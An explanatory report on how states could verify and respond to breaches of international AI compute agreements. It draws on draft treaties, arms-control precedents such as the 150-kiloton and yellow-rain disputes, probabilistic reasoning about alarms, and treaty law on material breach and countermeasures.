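# Responding to breaches of AI compute agreements: legal findings and strategic choices

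## What would a compute agreement require, and what would break it?

A compute agreement is a pact between states about the computing power ("compute") used for artificial intelligence, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The parties limit how much compute anyone may use to train an AI system, or declare their chips and large training runs to each other, and they accept some form of checking. No binding agreement of this kind appears to exist. Researchers have drafted several proposals, and much of the technical writing about them concerns how to detect violations. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare the checking methods in eight proposals (a GPU is the type of chip on which most AI runs), but say they do not go beyond detection. What to do next is an old problem in arms control, which the American strategist Fred Iklé put in 1961 as "After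 detection, what?"

### Why the drafts count chips

People worry about what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before it exists, so a rule limiting abilities would take effect too late. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would have preferred to limit abilities but settled for compute as the available proxy. They chose it because recent progress has come mainly from using more compute in training, the long calculation that sets a model's internal parameters. (Running the finished model is called "inference".) Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its day, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

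Chips are also suited to inspection because they have serial numbers, are expensive, and very few firms can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, three companies make nearly all the fast memory used with them, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Monitors at a few factories could, in principle, track every new chip from the production line to the building where it ends up.

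The buildings are also conspicuous if they are big enough. Analysts measure a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip, just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and gives off the same amount of heat.

The proxy's one serious weakness is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. If that continued, a job that takes 10,000 H100s today would need roughly 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. A fixed limit would therefore allow more capable systems each year, while a limit lowered to keep pace would soon cover clusters too small for anyone to detect from outside. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research on algorithms, which is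 far more intrusive than counting chips and much harder to check.

### How checking would work

Every draft agreement starts with declarations, in which a state lists its clusters, with their location and the number and type of chips, and gives notice of large training runs. Inspectors then compare the list with what they find. Some inspections would be routine, or even continuous, with people and tamper-proof cameras on site. Others would be challenge inspections, held at short notice when someone suspects a breach. Inspectors could measure a site's power use and network traffic, since training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does. They could also rerun part of a declared job to see whether it gives the declared result.

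Declarations and routine visits cover only what a state chooses to show. For the rest, each party would rely on whistleblowers, sales records and its national technical means, the treaty term for its own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools.

Chips that report their own use would make much of this easier. A secure circuit could record the chip's work or stop the chip from running without a valid licence. Such chips are not ready, and Scher and colleagues expect two to five years of development before a version could withstand attacks by a capable state, drawing on an earlier estimate from the Center for a New American Security. Until then, they want inspectors with physical access.

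Koopmanschap and Barten use cooling equipment to judge how small a hidden site intelligence services could find. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look odd on a building that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 resembles that on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for classifying satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Four misses in a single test are limited evidence, and Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

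All of that assumes the state is not trying to hide anything. If it is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be hard to conceal. Purchase records reduce this uncertainty but don't eliminate it. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

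### One draft with numbers

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement is among the most detailed. They work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They therefore designed the draft for a halt that might last decades and set its limits low.

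| Subject | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Above 10²² FLOP | The state reports it beforehand; inspectors must approve it and may monitor it |
| New training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chips in one place or on one network | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The state declares the site and opens it to monitoring |

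The limit on cluster size helps enforce the limit on runs, because a cluster too small to require declaration cannot practically carry out a banned run. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, on fairly optimistic assumptions about how efficiently the chips run. The limits are also high enough that hobbyists are unlikely to cross them by accident.

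Scher and colleagues call these figures guesses, and other drafters have chosen very different ones. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one bans runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and two set the limit at 10²⁷. Including the MIRI draft, the highest limit is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-V3 would have been illegal under the MIRI draft but would not have needed a licence under the two most permissive proposals. Whether a training run is a breach therefore depends on the terms of the particular agreement.

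### Four ways to break it

Breaches of an agreement like MIRI's fall into four main kinds: an excessive or undeclared training run, an undeclared cluster, obstruction of inspectors, and failure to control a company. (The draft also covers chip exports and research, which raise problems of their own.)

An excessive or undeclared training run comes closest to the danger the agreement is meant to prevent, and it may leave the least visible evidence. A hall of chips looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Proof would probably have to come from logs, measurements inside the building or someone who worked there. These breaches also vary widely in gravity, from a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP that a university forgot to report to a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

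Satellites and sales records can help detect an undeclared cluster because it is a physical object. The MIRI draft requires states to register their clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. It also forbids them from splitting up or moving chips to get under the limit. With deadlines like these, many breaches would probably be mundane, such as a late filing or a wrong serial number.

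Obstruction is the easiest breach to establish but the hardest to interpret. Under the draft, a state must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the order, and it may not interfere with other parties' satellites or conceal things from them. A state that refuses entry might be hiding a secret training run, or it might be protecting codebreakers who work in the building. The draft allows less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which helps, but this also gives a cheating state a plausible excuse for delay.

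A state's failure to control a company matters because private firms own many of the chips. Under the draft, each state promises not to conduct a forbidden run or permit one within its jurisdiction, and to halt and report any it discovers. Suppose a firm hides a run from its government, which then finds out, stops it and tells the other parties. The run exceeded the limit, but the government did what the agreement requires once it discovered the run. A government that ignored the run would be in a very different position, though it can be hard for other states to tell the two cases apart for some time.

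### What exists in December 2026

Current AI commitments require much less than any of these drafts would. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the process. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, although Trump described it as "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it provides no common auditor or single testing method.

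Most recently, US officials and the signatories of the AI accord met on 3 December and set some dates, though none of this binds one state to another. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 December for the internal teams and outside auditors, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards and a first review by the board committees.

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dedicated dialogue in November. Trump told reporters at the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety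 channel*. The channel was still not operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which relied on Reuters.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that mentions this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. In November 2024, by contrast, Presidents Biden and Xi put a narrower point, human control over the use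 of nuclear weapons, into both governments' written accounts, as Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported. The Shenzhen understanding has no published wording to judge compliance against, and it concerns the use of AI in war and sets no limit on chips or training.

Current policy on compute aims mainly to deny it to a rival. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy, as it tries to build its own. If China succeeds, a future agreement will have to monitor a second supply chain, and the case for counting chips at a few factories will be weaker. Elsewhere, there is some interest in international rules. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control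 call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body.

### States A and B

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to declare large training runs to each other. A's intelligence service reports a cluster of about 10,000 H100-equivalents in B that appears in none of B's declarations. That size is close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find, so A has reason both to take the report seriously and to doubt it. The report raises four separate questions, which a government in a hurry could easily conflate.

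A steady load of 10 megawatts could come from AI chips, but it could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a large hospital campus. If the building does hold AI chips, A still needs to find out who owns them, whether B's government knew about them, and whether anyone has used them to train AI models.

An unregistered cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would breach the MIRI draft once the registration period had passed, whatever its owner does with it. A and B promised only to declare large runs, so idle chips would not breach their agreement. Under that agreement, the cluster is at most evidence that an undeclared run has taken place or soon will.

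Ten thousand chips are about 0.05 per cent of the world total that Epoch AI counted. On the same optimistic assumptions as before, they could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Whether they matter therefore depends on what a run of a given size can produce and on how far ahead or behind B already is. The MIRI draft partly settles this in advance by presuming that any unauthorised development over its training limits aims at superintelligence. That saves time, but it treats a careless laboratory the same as a state racing to build it. B could also declare every chip it owns and break no rule, yet build up a stock that would let it rush ahead on the day it left the agreement.

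A could ask B for an explanation, seek an inspection, go public, build up its own capacity, or keep quiet and watch. Some of these options don't require proof of a breach, and even with proof, A would still have to decide which to choose. A also has to consider the risk to its source, since an accusation detailed enough to persuade others may show B how A found the site.

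## Who decides that a breach has occurred, and how sure must they be?

If state A's intelligence service reports an undeclared cluster in state B, A could decide for itself whether B has broken the agreement, raise the matter in a joint commission with B, or ask an international body to rule. States have tried all three methods in arms control. The methods differ in how fast they work, how much outsiders trust the result, and how much secret intelligence they can use.

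### Three ways to reach a finding

The United States has the best-documented system for judging breaches on its own. The president must by law report to Congress every year on how well the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The State Department writes the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, so it can draw on everything US intelligence knows, and it puts what it can't publish in secret annexes. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) uses "violation" when the government has determined that a state acted against a binding obligation, and "compliance concern" when the government has reason to suspect a breach but the facts or the law remain uncertain. It attaches no probability to either term. A could call B's cluster a "compliance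 concern" while it looked for more evidence.

A state that judges alone can move quickly because it needs nobody's consent, but it can still be slow. In February 2026 US officials publicly accused China of a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, called the event "a probable explosion" in Geneva, according to WSOC-TV's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test*. In Washington the same month he saw "very little possibility that it is anything but an explosion", according to RFE/RL's *New START*. China denies the charge. Yeaw cited data from a station in Kazakhstan that is part of the international network for monitoring nuclear tests. But Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the network, said it had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear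 weapons test in 2020* (2026). The United States may have further evidence that it cannot show, but other governments have no way of knowing.

The State Department's compliance reports are obviously weak on impartiality. The 2025 edition found the United States in compliance with all its obligations. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence. The 2024 and 2025 editions also dropped earlier complaints about Chinese missile transfers, according to The Washington Times (2026), although other State Department reports from those years still described Chinese firms supplying missile technology to Iran, North Korea and Pakistan. There may be an innocent explanation for the omission, but outsiders can't check it.

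The United States and the Soviet Union also had a joint commission, the Standing Consultative Commission. They created it in 1972, along with their first strategic arms agreements, to discuss compliance among other things. Delegations met privately in Geneva, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. This privacy let a government explain an odd-looking activity, or quietly stop it, without a public confession. But the commission had no judge, so a dispute could go on for as long as the two sides disagreed. Each side also had to decide how much to reveal about its sources, as A would.

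International bodies add inspectors who work for neither side. The 35-government Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can find a state in non-compliance by a simple majority. The 41-member Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) needs two-thirds for decisions of substance. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that findings by a neutral staff are harder to dismiss as political. That is plausible for the facts, but governments still vote on whether those facts amount to a breach. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance but made no such finding about South Korea's undeclared experiments.

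An international body also depends on its members for secret intelligence. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA has used satellite images and documents from governments, and that it asked for a special inspection in North Korea after receiving such material. But members choose what to share, and the body's staff may be unable to check how it was obtained.

Many agreements have no arrangements of this kind. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026) sorts 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four groups by their level of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent, had none. In the others, states could consult each other, reported on themselves, or accepted checks by an independent body. States concluded 17 agreements with independent checks in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and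 two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The count comes from a two-day research event, and it treats minor and major pacts equally, so it doesn't show what share of the world's weapons goes unchecked.

### From complaint to finding in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft sets out a full procedure in its Articles X and XI, borrowed largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If A and B had signed it, A would first notify B of its concern and inform both the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the head of its technical body. B would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

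Even five days may be too long, since B's cluster could pass the draft's training limit in about 28 hours, before B had to acknowledge the complaint. Scher and colleagues accept that the deadline may need to be shorter.

If B's explanation doesn't satisfy A, A can ask the Council for help. The Council shares what it knows and can tell the technical body to collect documents and hold closed meetings of experts. A can also request a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information" about dangerous AI activities, but the draft doesn't define "credible".

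Once the Council approves an inspection, other parties may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it until B lets the inspectors in. They would probably notice B removing racks of chips, but could much more easily miss a trained model, which B could copy over a network. Both A and B must approve the inspectors, who may pass on only information relevant to the agreement. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

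The Council then decides whether B broke the agreement. If it finds a breach, it can require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, make B give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which can include military strikes. The draft gives no standard of proof for this decision, despite the wide range of possible consequences.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, uses almost the same steps but distributes power very differently.

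| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first, with room to add others |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Finding of a breach | Majority | Consensus |
| Verification | By an international agency | By a technical body, alongside separate US and Chinese efforts that receive everything it collects |

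Under the earlier version, eight governments could send inspectors into the United States or China over that country's objections. Under the current version, if A and B are those two countries, B can block both an inspection of its own site and a finding against itself. The voting rules don't require the accused to step aside. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles this better. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes.

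Scher and colleagues give both countries a veto because no agreement can work without both, and powerful states will join only if the terms suit their security interests. As a safeguard, the United States and China would each assess compliance independently, using their own intelligence and all of the technical body's data. This should work reasonably well for declared sites. But if A suspected a hidden cluster and B vetoed the inspection, A would have little evidence beyond satellite images, sales records and informants. A would be judging alone again, and other countries would have to choose whom to believe.

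Using the veto wouldn't itself breach the draft, and it would be as hard to interpret as a refusal to admit inspectors.

Vetoes could also protect third countries. The United States and China would both have to approve an inspection in, say, a Gulf state, so either could block it to protect a partner. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have tended not to request challenge inspections when the suspect has a great-power patron. No state requested one in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They propose automatic triggers, so that unusual readings from compute monitoring would start an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. For undeclared sites, this would work only if the monitors also had data on power grids and chip sales, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend collecting.

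Majority voting has a different drawback, which is that powerful states may stay out of the agreement. Wan and colleagues point to the Convention on Cluster Munitions, whose negotiators allowed voting so that no single state could block them. It gained 111 signatures, but not those of the United States, Russia or China. A compute agreement without the United States and China would miss most of the AI development it was meant to control, so some form of veto is probably unavoidable. The veto could be narrower, though. For example, the accused state might lose its vote on whether inspectors go in but keep its vote on sanctions.

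### The 150-kiloton dispute

Even a body with ideal voting rules needs evidence it can interpret. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Both governments said they would observe the limit from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The United States had to estimate the size of Soviet tests from the earth tremors they caused.

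Distant stations measured the magnitude of the tremor, and analysts used a formula to convert it into an explosive yield. They had built the formula largely from tests in Nevada, where they knew the yields. But the hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the signal, while the older, colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it better. The same bomb therefore produced a reading about 0.35 magnitude units higher in Kazakhstan.

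Magnitude rises by about 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, so leaving the 0.35 difference uncorrected multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore look like one of about 400 kilotons.

American analysts corrected for the problem but disagreed about how large the correction should be. In 1984 President Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", while conceding that the evidence was ambiguous. Many seismologists thought his administration was using too small a correction. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the pattern of estimated yields was consistent with a Soviet Union that observed the 150-kiloton limit. Individual estimates above the limit didn't prove a violation, because if a country tests right at the limit and the errors fall evenly on both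 sides, about half the estimates will be above it.

The treaty's drafters had foreseen the problem and provided for the two sides to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests, but only after ratification, which took 16 years. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure an explosion at each test site with cables buried close to the device. The Soviet explosion fitted the larger correction. The governments then agreed on new rules for measuring tests on site, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

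### Yellow rain

The "yellow rain" affair began in September 1981, when Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in South-East Asia. His government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using fungal toxins in Laos and Cambodia, and later in Afghanistan. Such attacks would have breached the ban on biological and toxin weapons that the Soviet Union had signed in 1972.

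Refugees, many of them Hmong from Laos, said that aircraft had dropped a yellow substance on their villages and that people had then fallen ill or died. American officials also had leaves and other samples in which a laboratory had found fungal toxins.

The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that yellow spots from the supposed attacks consisted mostly of pollen. The grains had lost their protein, as they do after passing through a bee. In Thailand in 1984, the researchers were caught in a shower of yellow droppings from wild honeybees. British government scientists tested their own samples and found no toxins. American investigators later questioned refugees more carefully and found that much of the earlier testimony was unreliable.

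The US government has never formally withdrawn the charge, and some analysts still think attacks of some kind took place. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots but not every reported death. Still, the government had announced a grave breach based on a few laboratory results that others couldn't reproduce.

Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, writes that many of America's allies concluded as a result that they could not trust its handling of evidence. He adds that some governments may also have found it easier to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing anyone. A weak finding gives governments that excuse, which the next accuser then has to overcome.

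### Estimating a training run from outside

A would face a problem like the seismologists' if it tried to measure a training run in B. The usual estimate is the product of four numbers: how many chips took part, how many operations each can perform per second, what share of that speed they achieved, and how long they ran.

Suppose A is confident that B has 10,000 H100-equivalents in the building, and thinks B used them all to train one model for 30 to 60 days at 20 to 50 per cent of their rated speed. The training would then have taken between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Any figure in that range exceeds the MIRI limit of 10²⁴, but another draft sets the limit at 10²⁵, which is within the range, so under that draft A could not say whether B had committed a breach. If B was in fact using half the chips to answer customers' questions, A's estimate would be twice the true figure.

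The share of rated speed plays much the same role as the rock under Kazakhstan, because it depends on B's software and network, which B's engineers know well and A has to guess at. If B releases the finished model, A can instead estimate the compute by multiplying the number of active parameters (the internal values the model uses for each piece of text) by the amount of training text and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the usual figure, but the method relies on the developer's own account of how much text it used.

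States could reduce these errors by calibrating their methods before anyone makes an accusation. Each could run an agreed training job while the other estimated its size from outside, and then they could compare the estimate with the logs. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recommends joint tests of this general kind to establish what monitoring systems can detect and what secrets they leak. Daley models them on the work of a group of scientists who spent two decades developing ways to verify a ban on nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter cycles, as he says, because a calibration could go out of date with the next generation of chips or software.

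### How sure is sure enough?

No single standard of proof applies to disputes between states. In its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave charges. But in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about British warships that struck mines in Albanian waters, the court allowed more reliance on circumstantial evidence because a victim often can't obtain direct proof from another state's territory. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt. A would be in a similar position, since the best evidence about the cluster is inside a building that B controls.

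Most disputes never reach a court, and governments decide for themselves how sure they must be. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each government had decided how much doubt it would tolerate, and Daley observes that neither number came from a seismologist. How much doubt is acceptable also depends on what the accuser plans to do next.

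Probability can at least show how strongly a single alarm suggests a breach. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a country like B is cheating, and that A's monitoring raises an alarm in 90 per cent of cases where there is a breach and in 5 per cent of cases where there isn't.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 countries would be cheating, and 45 of them would set off an alarm. Of the 950 innocent countries, 5 per cent, or about 47, would also set one off. Only 45 of roughly 92 alarms would therefore be genuine, so the chance that B is cheating is about 49 per cent. The chance is this low, even with a monitoring system that sounds very accurate, because breaches are rare.

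A second alarm helps a lot if it is independent of the first. It would go off for about 40 of the 45 cheats but only two or three of the 47 innocent countries, so the probability of a breach rises to about 94 per cent when both alarms go off.

Real alarms are rarely independent. Two satellites might both raise an alarm over the same cooling towers, which turn out to belong to a chemical plant. Suppose an innocent country that has already set off one false alarm has a 50 per cent chance of setting off the second. Then the probability of a breach after two alarms is only about 63 per cent. Similarly, analysts put all the Soviet tests through the same formula, so an error in the correction affected every result, and each new explosion added less evidence than it seemed to.

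The starting estimate matters just as much. An ally that trusts B and puts the chance of cheating at 1 per cent would be about 15 per cent sure after the first alarm, while a hawkish official who starts at 20 per cent would be about 82 per cent sure. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they may still accuse each other of bad faith.

A won't know its true error rates either, and nobody can yet supply good ones for AI monitoring. So an agreement shouldn't set a numerical threshold for establishing a breach, such as 95 per cent. It would be more useful to require the accuser to state its uncertainty, say which pieces of evidence share a source, and explain what would change its mind. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could examine sensitive methods in private and publish its conclusions with a range of uncertainty.

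### Whose breach is it?

Even if A proves that someone carried out a forbidden run, it still has to show that B is responsible. A 2026 dispute gives some idea of the difficulty, although it concerns American export rules rather than an agreement between states.

In July the White House accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, of training its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand with Nvidia GB300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China. It also accused the company of copying an Anthropic model. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations baseless, according to the Thai outlet MGR Online's *รู้จัก Moonshot AI สตาร์ทอัปที่จีนถูกสหรัฐฯ กล่าวหา แอบใช้ไทยเป็นฐานฝึก AI ขโมยเทคโนโลยี* (2026). Moonshot did not respond, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

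Even if Moonshot used the Thai servers, it may not have broken any rule. Renting restricted chips abroad was a loophole at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. The White House official had made the more serious allegation that Moonshot obtained the chips illegally. Whether Moonshot broke a rule would therefore depend on how the servers got to Thailand and who arranged it.

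Later reports don't settle the matter. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* cites filings with Beijing regulators that reportedly show Moonshot renting 32 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. But it signed those contracts in August, after the accusation, so they don't show how it trained K3. In November the United States moved to close the loophole. Moonshot then reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026), and data centres already serving large Chinese customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. An investigator would therefore need to know the date of any rental as well as its location.

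If the same facts had involved a training run over the limit in a compute agreement that both China and Thailand had signed, Moonshot would have carried out the run and a data centre company would have supplied the chips. The two governments might have known everything or nothing about it. Under the general law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct isn't automatically its government's. It counts as the government's if the company acts on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, which is hard to prove from outside.

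In the MIRI draft, states promise not to permit forbidden runs, which makes this easier. Thailand would be answerable because the chips are on its territory, and China arguably because the company is based there. The draft is more explicit about banned research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three states must prevent the part that happens under its authority. But a government can hardly stop a run it has no way to discover, so a fair finding would still have to consider what the government knew and what checks it had required.

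A developer could make a breach harder to establish by splitting the work. If three cloud providers in three countries each handled 4 × 10²³ FLOP of one training run, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the MIRI limit, but no single provider or host government would see a run above it. Daley treats distributed runs as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding hidden chips. To solve it, investigators would need to match customer records across all three companies. The providers may be the best witnesses to such a breach, but they would have reason to fear that their own governments would get the blame.

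## What does international law allow after a breach?

Suppose A has established that B trained a large model without declaring it. A can respond lawfully in several ways, though no general rule obliges it to respond. It may be able to suspend or end the agreement. Within strict limits, it may break a promise of its own to pressure B. It may also take unfriendly steps that were already lawful before the breach, such as refusing to sell B more chips.

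The rules on suspending and ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which has 119 parties, including China and Russia. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. American officials nevertheless accept that much of it reflects customary law, which binds states because they consistently follow certain practices as a matter of legal obligation.

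### Which breaches count as material

Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* applies only to a "material breach". A breach is material if a government repudiates the treaty without legal grounds, for example by announcing that it will ignore the treaty, or if it violates a rule essential to achieving the treaty's "object or purpose".

Under Article 60, whether a violation counts depends on the importance of the provision violated, and the text doesn't mention the size of the violation. A and B made their agreement so that each would know about the other's large training runs, so the duty to declare them is plainly essential. Read literally, Article 60 would therefore cover a run that B declared a week late. A tribunal would probably reject that result, but A and B could avoid a dispute by agreeing in advance which failures are serious enough to count.

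Verification rules may also be essential. The UN lawyers who drafted the article noted in 1966 that a secondary provision can matter a great deal to a state's decision to join a treaty. If B locked out inspectors under the MIRI draft, A would have a good argument that the breach was material, even without evidence of a training run.

A material breach doesn't end a treaty automatically. Article 60 entitles the other side to invoke the breach but doesn't require it to. The other side can also suspend only part of the treaty.

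### If A and B have a two-state treaty

In a two-state treaty, A could respond to a material breach by B by ending the treaty or by suspending all or part of it. Both options have a drawback for A, because they release B from the same obligations as A. If A ended the treaty, B would no longer have to declare any training runs. If A suspended only the duty to declare runs, it would still lose the declarations it wanted from B for as long as the suspension lasted. During a suspension, neither state may obstruct a return to the treaty.

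A also has to follow the procedure in Article 65. It must notify B in writing of what it proposes to do and why, and then normally wait three months. If B doesn't object, A can go ahead. If B objects, as it almost certainly would, the two must seek a settlement through negotiation, arbitration or other peaceful means. After 12 months without one, either could ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Forming a five-member commission would take up to about four months, and the commission would then have 12 months to issue a non-binding report. The process could easily take 28 months from B's objection, while B's cluster could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours.

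Article 65 allows a shorter wait in cases of "special urgency" but doesn't define the term. It also allows a state that has already stopped performing to give notice later, in reply to a complaint. Lawyers disagree about how far a state may act while an objection is pending. The conciliation rules don't bind the United States, which never ratified them.

A state that waits risks losing its right to invoke a breach. Under Article 45, it loses that right if, once it knows the facts, it expressly agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it has accepted that. The article sets no time limit. If A knew about B's run and kept exchanging declarations for two years without objecting, B could argue that A had acquiesced. Mere suspicion probably wouldn't count, since the rule depends on awareness of the facts. A can protect itself simply by sending B a private note that reserves its rights,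 without revealing how it found the site.

### Hungary's premature termination

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work on its part in 1989, citing environmental dangers. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building, on its own territory, a substitute that would divert the river. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that the treaty would end six days later. Czechoslovakia began the diversion that October.

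The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary had acted too soon. The diversion was unlawful, but in May it was five months away, and the building work that preceded it was not a breach. Hungary had suffered no injury from Czechoslovakia's conduct either on the day it gave notice or six days later. The court also held that the treaty was still in force, even though both countries had broken it.

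If the agreement only requires declarations of training runs, B's cluster of 10,000 idle chips is preparation rather than a breach, and A would be in Hungary's position if it ended the treaty over the cluster. Under the MIRI draft, the undeclared cluster is itself a breach. States that want the right to respond before a dangerous run begins should therefore insist on a rule that requires clusters to be declared.

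### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act by A that would normally be unlawful but is excused because B acted unlawfully first. It lets A put pressure on B while B's obligations remain in force. The main statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The General Assembly took note of the Commission's articles in December 2001 without turning them into a treaty, but international courts often rely on them.

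Any breach for which B is responsible can justify countermeasures, even if it isn't material. A may use them only to get B to stop and make reparation, not to punish it. A could still take countermeasures if B's training run ended before anyone found it. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) explains that countermeasures may continue until the wrongdoer has made reparation, because otherwise a state could escape them by completing the wrongful act. For B, reparation might mean deleting the model or placing it under supervision, though A would find it hard to check that B hadn't kept a copy.

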